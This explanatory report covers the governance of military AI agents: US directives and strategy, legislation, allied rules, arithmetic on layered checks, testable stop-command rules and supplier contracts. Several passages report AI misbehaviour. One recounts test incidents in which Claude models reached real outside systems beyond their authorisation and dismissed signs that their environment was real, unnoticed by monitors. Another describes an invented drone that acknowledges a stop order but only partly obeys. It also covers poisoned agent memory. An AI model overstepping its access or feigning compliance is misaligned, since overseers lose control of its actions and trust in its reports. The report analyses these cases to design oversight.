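# Governing military AI agents: ethical guidelines, compliance monitoring and human oversight alongside technical controls

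## Military AI agents and the safeguards around them

A military AI agent is software that pursues a goal for an armed force over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as databases, sensors or other software. Armed forces are adopting agents to sift intelligence, defend computer networks, plan operations and help commanders find targets. Some safeguards are technical controls that engineers build into the system or its surroundings, such as restricted tools, a geographic boundary or a shutdown switch. Other safeguards, called governance layers, work through people and institutions. These are written rules, compliance monitoring (checking, during use or in later audits, whether a system and its users follow the rules) and human oversight (a person's power to understand, approve, correct or stop what the system does).

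The field is moving fast, most visibly in the United States. In January 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, released a new AI strategy. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the department orders officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI and foresees using agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). By December the department was setting deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

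### What makes a system an agent

In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) distinguish autonomy, the power to act and decide independently, from agency, the degree to which a system can adapt its way to a goal in a complex environment with little direct supervision. A landmine has crude autonomy but no agency. A system's degree of agency depends on how complex its environment and goal are, how much it does unaided and how well it adapts. Rickli and Knappe warn that many products sold as agents are chatbots or assistants.

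Most of the current interest is in agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how the model works in a loop. It reads the context and the operator's intent, plans some steps, calls a tool (such as a database search or a command to a sensor), assesses the result and repeats the process until it meets the goal. In one of the paper's examples, a commander suspects that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks the agent, in ordinary words, to work out which. The agent searches all the sensor feeds, finds that three cameras caught a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and returns a probable answer with its reasoning. Older software could raise an alert when something crossed a perimeter, but only if a programmer had thought to define that perimeter beforehand.

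Davidovic attributes this usefulness to four features: initiative, interpretation, goal-directed behaviour and a memory that carries over from step to step. An agent with initiative can point a drone at something new without going back to the operator. An agent that interprets can treat a patrol's mention of "a small convoy" and a video of four vehicles as evidence about the same thing. But each feature also creates a way for the system to depart from what the commander meant. Sahoo (2026) notes in *The Controllability Trap* that an agent can misinterpret an instruction, unlike older automation such as a drone that follows fixed waypoints.

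### Decision support, weapons and the line between them

An agent can form part of either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon system, because "agent" describes how the software works, while the other two terms describe the role of human decisions between the software's output and the use of force.

A decision-support system sorts information or recommends options and leaves the formal decision to a person. The best-known current example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces reportedly used in the 2026 war against Iran. According to Rickli and Knappe, the language model inside it proposed hundreds of targets and listed their coordinates in order of importance.

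An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. A recent example may be the small winged Russian drone that crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreck and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI pick the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. The claim that the drone was autonomous comes from one side in the war, based on its examination of the wreck. Claims about Ukraine's own forces are no better established. Small Wars Journal's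 *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) cites an unconfirmed report that in about mid-2024 they tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

Agent Network is the clearest US example of military AI agents in the strict sense. The Department of War announced it in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and, within seconds, give commanders options based on what they find. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, the agents are decision-support tools.

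That offers some comfort, but the line is less clear than the definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the same hardware, configured differently, engages on its own. A Ukrainian interceptor drone is also close to the line. According to *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the operator selects an incoming drone and orders the attack, after which the system guides itself to the target, identifies it and destroys it. The interceptor falls just short of the definition because a person chose the target, even though the machine makes the final identification.

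The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems still matters for safeguards because the two cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun find that safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on limits that people set in advance (target types, duration, area) and on ways to intervene, such as a kill switch. For decision support, the main concern is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. An agent that writes target reports needs both kinds of safeguard, since its reports may go to an officer now and, after a change of settings, to a weapon later.

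### What the law asks of commanders

International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) binds the people who use military AI agents. The principle of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The principle of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. National policy adds to these duties, in the United States chiefly through Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

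Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime, which software cannot do. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, worry about an accountability gap here, which they think is widest for battle-management agents, whose interacting parts can behave in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain. People should still be held responsible despite this gap, so someone has to be able to show afterwards who set the agent its task and what that person could have known and stopped.

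### One agent, four safeguards

Suppose a brigade assigns an AI agent to watch a river crossing overnight, using four drones and some roadside cameras, and to report any military convoy. The agent can steer the drones, search an intelligence database and send reports to the staff who plan strikes. It has no weapon, but a wrong report could still lead to a strike on a bus.

| Safeguard | What it does for the river-crossing agent | What it needs from elsewhere |
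|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Keep the drones inside a set area; let the agent read the database but not alter it; cut the agent off on command | Someone with authority to decide where the area ends |
| Written rules | Set out what the agent may watch, who may act on its reports and who may change its limits | Engineers who turn the rules into settings, and staff who follow them |
| Compliance monitoring | Compares what the agent and its users did with what the rules allow | Complete logs, and rules precise enough to check against |
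| Human oversight | Has an officer approve each report before it reaches the strike planners, and halt the agent if need be | Time, the evidence behind the report and a stop command that works |

Software can enforce a boundary on the drones' flight very reliably, but a person has to decide where the boundary goes. If it is drawn tightly around the crossing, the drones stay away from the village upstream, but the agent also misses the convoy waiting behind the ridge. The supplier's engineers can't settle that trade-off in advance. A commander who knows the mission has to make the decision, and there has to be a written rule about who may move the boundary at any hour.

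The officer who reviews the reports depends in turn on the engineers to log how the agent reached its conclusions. To assess a "probable convoy", the officer needs to see which images the agent used, how old the database entry was and what evidence the agent discounted. Without that log, the officer can review only the agent's confidence. The officer is "in the loop" for reports, because each one waits for approval, but probably only "on the loop" for the drones' movements, supervising them with power to intervene. That power depends on a radio link. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time.

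A working link is not enough either, because an agent can acknowledge an order without fully carrying it out. In a scenario that Sahoo constructs, a commander orders surveillance drones to disregard a suspected false target, and one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The scenario is invented, but it shows that a test of the stop command has to measure whether the agent's behaviour changes, not whether it replies. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) explains that "governability", one of the five ethical principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020, calls for deactivation protocols in AI systems. Engineers still have to build the means of deactivation, and an operator has to know when to use it.

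Tighter technical controls do not make human oversight unnecessary. In *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) recommend giving an agent the fewest permissions it can work with, listing the tools it may call, and separating tools that only read from tools that act. They argue that such measures are necessary but insufficient, because many failures begin with what an agent has come to believe. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can bias everything it does later, even though the model and tools remain intact. Suppose the river-crossing agent has a stored note that grey trucks on this road are always military. It could stay inside its boundary, use only permitted tools and still repeatedly send wrong reports. Catching the error would take someone with local knowledge, such as that the local bakery also uses grey trucks.

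The US Army's cyber force combines human oversight of AI agents with technical controls. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports an account by Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command. A task force created in April 2026 trains agents for jobs such as network analysis and first runs them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them, and the command gradually lets the agents into the Army's part of the defence network. Eubank says the command treats each agent like a basic human operator, "only allowed to do so much", and reduces the guardrails step by step as the agents learn.

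The safeguards depend on each other most at that last step. People decide whether to loosen a technical control, and the only sound basis for that decision is a record of past behaviour. Eubank reports that none of the agents has strayed so far, but this is a commander's own account of a young programme, and it can be no more reliable than the monitoring it is based on.

Scale makes monitoring harder. In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a defence intelligence security official told Defense One that many offices are starting to deploy agents, that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. In the same article, Illia Pashkov, founder of the company SINT Labs, says the danger is a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". His list is fair,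 but it omits the rules that set how much an agent may do on its own. Outsiders can check only what a ministry publishes. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office that leads Agent Network became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and that experts urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about it, as the office had done under its old name.

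### When isolation fails

Isolating an AI agent from the outside world does not remove the need for human oversight or for sound judgement in the agent, because the isolation can fail. In September 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models being tested for cybersecurity skills gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. This happened because a misconfiguration had left a supposedly isolated test environment open to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models, which tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and it called secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers of defence.

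The mistake was organisational. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes clear that the open connection was in an environment run by an outside partner. The isolation was therefore only as reliable as the two organisations' arrangements for checking it. The logs did not help until someone searched them properly. Anthropic found one of the incidents, from January 2026, only in August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 records had missed it. Military systems involve many more parties, including suppliers, integrators, network administrators and units in the field, and any of them can leave a connection open that the others believe is closed.

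### The arithmetic of layered checks

The usual response to imperfect safeguards is to use several. A simple calculation shows how much this can help and how easily the benefit is lost. The figures are illustrative and were not measured on a real system.

Suppose the river-crossing agent's reports pass through three checks before they reach the strike planners: an automatic filter on the quality of the evidence, the reviewing officer, and a monitoring cell that compares reports with the logs. Each check misses 10% of wrong reports, and the misses are independent, so a wrong report that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Out of 10,000 wrong reports, 1,000 get past the filter, 100 of those get past the officer, and 10 of those get past the monitoring cell, so the three checks together miss only 0.1%.

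Operational pressure is any condition that cuts the time, staff or attention available for checks. If it raises each miss rate to 50%, the number missed is 5,000 after the first check, 2,500 after the second and 1,250 after the third, for a combined miss rate of 12.5%. Each check is five times worse, but the system as a whole is 125 times worse because the miss rates multiply, which is also why the layers were so strong in calm conditions.

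Independence is the more fragile assumption. Suppose that 2% of the wrong reports contain a shared fault that defeats all three checks at once. Stale data is a good example: if the filter, the officer and the monitoring cell all rely on a database that still lists a building as a barracks, all three will approve the same mistake. If *m* is the miss rate of each check and *s* the share of cases with the common fault, the combined miss rate is

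*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*³

If *s* is 2% and *m* is 10%, the total is 2% plus 0.098%, or about 2.1%. This is about twenty times the original figure, even with no pressure on anyone. Adding pressure raises the total to about 14%.

By this formula, adding a fourth check that relies on the same database lowers the calm figure only from 2.1% to 2.01%, which hardly justifies paying another officer. Giving one of the three existing checks a separate source, such as a fresh image from a sensor the agent does not control, lowers it to about 0.3%, if that check then catches 90% of the shared faults, as it does with other faults.

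Monitors can repeat an agent's mistakes in practice. Anthropic tested some new monitors on the records of its incidents and found that they would have missed the most serious one, because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was a simulation. A human reviewer can make the same error, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely.

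Davidovic takes this argument furthest, concluding that armed forces cannot justifiably use language-model agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. When such an agent fuses battlefield data, it decides which sensors to trust and which conflicts to resolve before a person sees anything. Davidovic argues that the person's judgement therefore no longer serves the function that law and policy expect of it. In terms of the calculation, the officer's check is no longer independent of the agent. The argument is strongest where the officer has only the agent's picture. It is somewhat weaker where the officer can call up the raw images and has ten minutes to look at them, though that time is the first thing lost when the tempo is high.

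An advantage of technical controls is that fatigue does not weaken them. A flight boundary works as well at the end of a difficult week as at the start. But somebody usually has the authority to widen it, and that person is under the same pressure as everyone else.

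## Writing ethical principles as rules that bind

An officer's authority to widen an agent's boundary comes from a written rule. Armed forces have many such rules for AI, from treaties to a toolkit on a website. They differ in who can change them and what happens to someone who ignores them. A principle like "AI should be governable" can appear in any of them, and where it appears largely affects whether it constrains anyone under pressure. The wording matters as much, because two people reading the same logs should be able to agree on whether somebody broke the rule.

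### The ladder of rules

The table ranks the main kinds of written rule by legal force, with American examples below the level of treaties.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The Geneva Conventions | The member states, by agreement; a single state can usually withdraw | The state answers to other states; courts can try individuals for war crimes |
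| Statute | The annual defence authorisation act | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Hearings, withheld money, sometimes a court case |
| Presidential memorandum | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (2026) | The president alone | The president can discipline or dismiss officials |
| Department directive | Directive 3000.09 | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Reviewers can refuse a weapon approval; superiors can discipline staff |
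| Memo | The six Responsible AI tenets (2021) | The official who signed it, or a successor | A superior may ask for an explanation |
| Strategy | The Responsible AI implementation pathway (2022) | The department's leaders | Offices miss their tasks, and someone may notice |
| Toolkit | The Responsible AI Toolkit (2023) | The office that maintains it | Nothing |

In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz describes the 2021 tenets for responsible AI as a memo and "not a department instruction", though people who build AI for the Pentagon understood them to be important. The review of Pentagon AI projects that she directed for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, found that teams followed the tenets unevenly.

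A lower rule cannot lawfully override a higher one, but an official who can't get something at one level can sometimes get much of it at a lower level. For example, the planned Autonomous Warfare Command would need legislation to become a new unified combatant command. Yet Vincent reports that the project's leaders have told the department that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That may be lawful, but it makes the need for a statute less of an obstacle than the hierarchy of rules suggests.

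### From five principles to 64 lines of effort

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- **Responsible:** people use judgement and care, and remain answerable for the AI.
- **Equitable:** staff take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the people concerned understand the technology and can audit its data and design.
- **Reliable:** the AI has defined uses, and testers check it within those uses throughout its life.
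- **Governable:** people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.

These principles are hard to disagree with, which is part of the problem. They set no thresholds and don't specify who is responsible for meeting them. An auditor checking whether a targeting tool was equitable would first have to decide how much bias was too much, and then find out who was supposed to measure it.

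The department spent the next three years trying to make the principles more practical. A 2021 memo set out six areas of work, which it called tenets: governance, users' trust, the product life cycle, checking requirements, cooperation with outsiders and the workforce. In 2022 the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided these into 64 lines of effort, meaning tasks with lead offices. A public toolkit followed in 2023. Dividing the work into tasks was progress because it made it possible to see when an office was late. But even if all 64 tasks had been completed, the staff of a particular programme would still not have known what its AI had to achieve before anyone used it.

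### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The principles gained more force in January 2023, when the Department of Defense wrote them into a new version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Anyone who designs or uses AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must now act consistently with them. Three years after adopting the principles, the department still had to work out how to test for them, and the directive instructs its research and AI chiefs to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for putting them into practice.

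The central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this requires human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control a weapon by hand. The US government argued in 2018 that "appropriate" has to be flexible because the right amount of judgement varies between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

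There is a good case for flexibility. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may have seconds, and a rule that demanded separate approval of each shot could lose them the ship, whereas a drone circling a town for an hour leaves far more time. The drawback is that nobody can say how much judgement is enough. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A commander who gives each target four seconds and another who gives each one ten minutes can both claim an appropriate level of judgement, and the directive contains no figure that an auditor could use to contradict either.

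The directive's procedural requirements are much firmer. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or get more input from its operator.

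The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the research chief. By then its developers must have demonstrated the training and the operator's controls, set up monitoring and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If substantial changes to its algorithms, missions or targets later take it outside the approval, it must go through both reviews again.

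Several categories of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming equipment, such as missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, are also exempt. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if the most it can do independently is attack a tank column that an operator has selected. If it can hunt for any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, and its makers need the three signatures.

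The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's glossary does not define urgency, and people under operational pressure tend to judge their own needs as urgent.

For most AI agents, though, the largest gap is the directive's limited scope. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore probably doesn't cover the river-crossing agent from the previous section, which has no weapon, or the Army's network-defence agents. It probably doesn't cover Agent Network either, if that system only offers options to commanders. The five principles still apply to all of these systems, but without the senior review that gives the principles most of their practical force.

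### What Congress has made law

Congress has passed three statutes about the directive, all of which impose reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, they require notice to the defence committees of any change within 30 days, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and notice to Congress of waivers. A secretary could abolish the human-judgement standard without breaking these laws, as long as the committees were told in time and given an explanation.

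The waiver duty is the most useful of the three because it applies when the department waives the review. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the department must send an unclassified notice within 30 days that gives its reasons, describes the weapon and states how long it expects the waiver to last. They also note that Congress does not require an update if the department extends a waiver beyond the expected date, so an emergency exception could run for years after a single notice. Repeated extensions would be a good sign that the review had stopped working.

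Outsiders learn even less, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

A separate part of the 2026 defence act extends to AI that is not a weapon. Congress told the department to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models, including their compliance with ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year. The law therefore guarantees an assessment of an office assistant with fifty thousand users but not of an agent that helps forty analysts choose targets, even though the agent could matter far more.

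### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo setting out the department's new AI strategy, which changed the meaning of "Responsible AI". The term had referred to the five principles and the oversight and testing built around them. In the memo it mostly describes the models, which should give objective answers free of ideological tuning and come without suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

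Basumallik and colleagues quote the memo's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They set this beside a provision of the 2026 defence act on security standards for AI contractors, which requires the department to weigh the cost of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. The statute outranks the memo, so officials must still weigh the two, but the secretary they work for has already said that moving too slowly is generally the greater risk.

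The memo left Directive 3000.09 in force, so before approving a weapon that uses AI, senior reviewers must still confirm that it is consistent with the 2022 Responsible AI pathway. But a reviewer might reasonably wonder how much of the 2022 programme the department's leaders still want.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Donald Trump changed the rules at a higher level on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11. Under its four policy pillars, agencies should adopt AI faster, adapt commercial products where they can, assure themselves that the technology is reliable and controllable, and keep commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which is close to the old principle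 of governability.

One sentence in NSPM-11 rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance, which included a list of AI uses forbidden to national security agencies. The guidance lasted about nineteen months. The new memorandum expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government, so an outsider could not sue over a breach of it.

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of a revised text. The department may have finished one without publishing it, since the 2024 statute requires it to notify the defence committees but not the public. The 2023 version is still the one for people outside the government to work from.

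The same deadline applied to a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems generally, and to a classified annex. The general policy may matter more for agents than the directive does, because it could cover software that no one would consider a weapon.

### The argument over the rewrite

The White House argues that earlier administrations imposed undue bureaucracy while competitors pressed ahead with little regard for human oversight. Hegseth has similarly complained about staffing and committee cycles that take months or years, and a directive that requires two rounds of senior signatures is an obvious candidate for trimming. The US government also made a humanitarian argument in a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons, maintaining that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That is possible, but it has to be shown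 for each weapon, which is the purpose of the reviews.

A better argument for change is that the definitions are outdated. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. If officials adopted this idea, many targeting agents would come under the directive for the first time, so a rewrite could tighten the rules as well as loosen them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also sees a gap in the definitions but would rather update them than start over.

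The old text of the directive, from 2023, requires rigorous testing of any AI in a weapon, and new tests after changes. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it. The directive does lack a detailed protocol, but a document of this kind would normally leave that to others.

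In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued that weaker reviews would raise the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that American forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries, and that a government might withdraw them after a bad accident. He argued that this would give an adversary a reason to cause one deliberately, by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong target. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this danger and whether its autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

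The letter predates any revised text, so its warnings can only be about what a revision might do. Its strength is that its case rests on the department's own priorities, so even someone who cares only about American military power has a reason to want the reviews.

Others thought the directive was too weak from the start. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the department is serious about having a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. On this view, restoring the 2023 text would do little to solve those problems.

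When the revision appears, its direction will mostly be clear from whether its definition of a weapon system now includes targeting software and whether it keeps the second review, before fielding. That review is the last point at which senior officials can stop a finished weapon that works badly. A revision that kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but dropped the review would be much weaker, even if it looked much the same in a press release.

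### Moving the standard into statute

Both chambers of Congress responded in their drafts of the defence bill for 2027. The Senate committee's draft would write the human-judgement standard and the existing review process into law. According to Liang, it would also make the standard more specific by requiring systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, fail in a way that lets people take manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The department would log failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

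This is much more precise. An investigator can establish whether a system kept records of its target selection, but not whether it met a standard as vague as "appropriate". However, the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it leaves unclear what would happen to the present waiver. It relies heavily on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions, but a statutory duty to test does not provide the staff to do it, and the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds this year.

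The House draft is less detailed. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and terminate a use of force. For AI agents, this may be the most valuable requirement in either draft, because those people would have to be named before anything goes wrong.

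If the standard is codified, a detailed rule about AI could be out of date within a year or two, and Congress is slow to change laws. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause that would force Congress to review the rule after one or two years. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated with the House, and its wording may differ greatly from both drafts.

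### Rules beyond the United States

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted five principles of its own in 2022 and issued JSP 936, a department-wide directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive separates what staff must do from what they should do, and it requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI ethics. Its main advantage over Directive 3000.09 is that it covers AI across defence, armed or not, so it would apply to a British version of the river-crossing agent. It is only about as binding as the American directive, though, and ministers can rewrite it without Parliament's approval.

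In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles that clearly overlap with the American list: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These are political commitments, and NATO cannot punish an ally that neglects them. They are most useful when allies share systems, because an officer from one country can ask another's engineers about governability and expect them to understand the term.

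The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023, has a wider reach, with 58 endorsing states as of November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also creates no legal obligation, so an endorsing state that ignored it would face embarrassment at most.

A treaty could do more, but states are not close to one. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group of government experts leading the talks had a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding beforehand whether it would be binding. As of March 2026, there was still no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. About 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the United States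 does not support. The talks work by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

China's stated position sounds stricter than the American one but may permit more in practice. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, adding a stop button is enough to make it exempt. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, so on that reading the ban would barely restrict the states that support it.

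### Making "governable" testable

Governability appears in the American and NATO lists, and China's paper has a version of it in the idea of a weapon that people can stop. It is a good principle on which to try the conversion into a rule. A first attempt for the river-crossing agent might read: "Operators must be able to stop the agent." An engineer could satisfy that with a button that worked once in a demonstration. Here is a stricter version, with invented figures:

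> When the duty officer gives the stop command, all four drones must abandon their task and turn toward the holding point within ten seconds. The brigade operations officer is responsible for this rule. Before deployment and after every software update, testers from outside the brigade give the command 59 times at random moments, some of them under jamming, and time the drones. If any drone misses the limit, the agent loses permission to steer drones until engineers have fixed the fault and the agent has passed a full new set of trials. Only the division commander may suspend this rule, in writing, for up to 72 hours.

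The rule now has an owner, a test, a threshold and a consequence. The testers time the agent's movement because it can acknowledge an order without obeying it, as the drone does in Sahoo's scenario.

The number 59 comes from a short calculation. If the stop command fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance of 59 straight successes is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if the command works in all 59 trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time. To say the same for 1%, they would need 299 trials without a failure.

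Someone has to decide whether up to one failed stop in twenty is tolerable. It might be for an unarmed drone watching a river, but it would be a very poor standard for an armed one. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions the agent will meet, and an enemy will try to make those conditions different.

Writing out the rule reveals a problem that is harder to see in the principle, which is that the stop command may never arrive under heavy jamming. To meet the ten-second limit even then, engineers would have to make the drones turn back on their own after a few seconds without contact. The enemy could then drive the drones away from the crossing by switching on a jammer. If the drones instead carry on for twenty minutes without contact, the brigade keeps its view of the river, but nobody can stop a drone that has gone wrong. Both options are defensible, and a commander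 should choose between them before the deployment, with the engineers present.

Figures like these belong in lower-level rules, which testers can revise after a bad week of trials. The duty to give each rule an owner, a test and a consequence belongs at a higher level, where the people the rule inconveniences cannot change it. The division commander holds the power to suspend the rule because the brigade will want an exception when it is shortest of staff. Written suspensions also give early warning that a rule is being bypassed. If the division has suspended it on nine of the past ten weekends, the brigade is in practice operating without it.

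Governability also requires detecting unintended behaviour, which is harder to write as a rule. One option is to plant known faults, such as a database entry two years out of date, and count how many the staff catch before a report goes out. This measures detection only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

### Rules addressed to the agents

Engineers can also write rules for the agents themselves in the instructions given to a model before it acts. Like rules for people, these rules need an owner and an explicit requirement, especially when several agents share a job.

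Suppose the brigade splits the river-crossing job between an agent that steers the drones, one that searches the database and one that writes reports. Each might leave it to the others to check how old a database entry is. A written safety specification for the whole team could require the report-writing agent to state the date of every entry it uses and to hold back any report that uses an entry more than 30 days old. This would take very little effort to try. The brigade could also name one agent as safety lead to check that the others have followed the specification.

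An enemy could still plant a false entry with a recent date, and an agent that loses its radio link may be unable to consult the safety lead. A safety lead that runs on the same model as its teammates may also miss the same errors they do, and would then add much less protection than a separate check. Being named safety lead also doesn't make an agent legally responsible. If a wrong report leads to a strike on a bus, no court can try the agent, so the brigade still has to name an officer alongside it.

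## Setting limits in contracts with AI suppliers

Private companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford figures in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). An armed force that builds an agent on one of these models may therefore be subject to the supplier's usage policy, which sets written limits on what customers may do with its models. How much these limits constrain use depends on what the supplier can see once the model is running on a classified network, and in the best-documented case it could see nothing.

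### What a supplier can see and do

That case is Anthropic's, and most of the undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and holds customers to a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has weaker safeguards. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't alter or shut down a model that the department has deployed.

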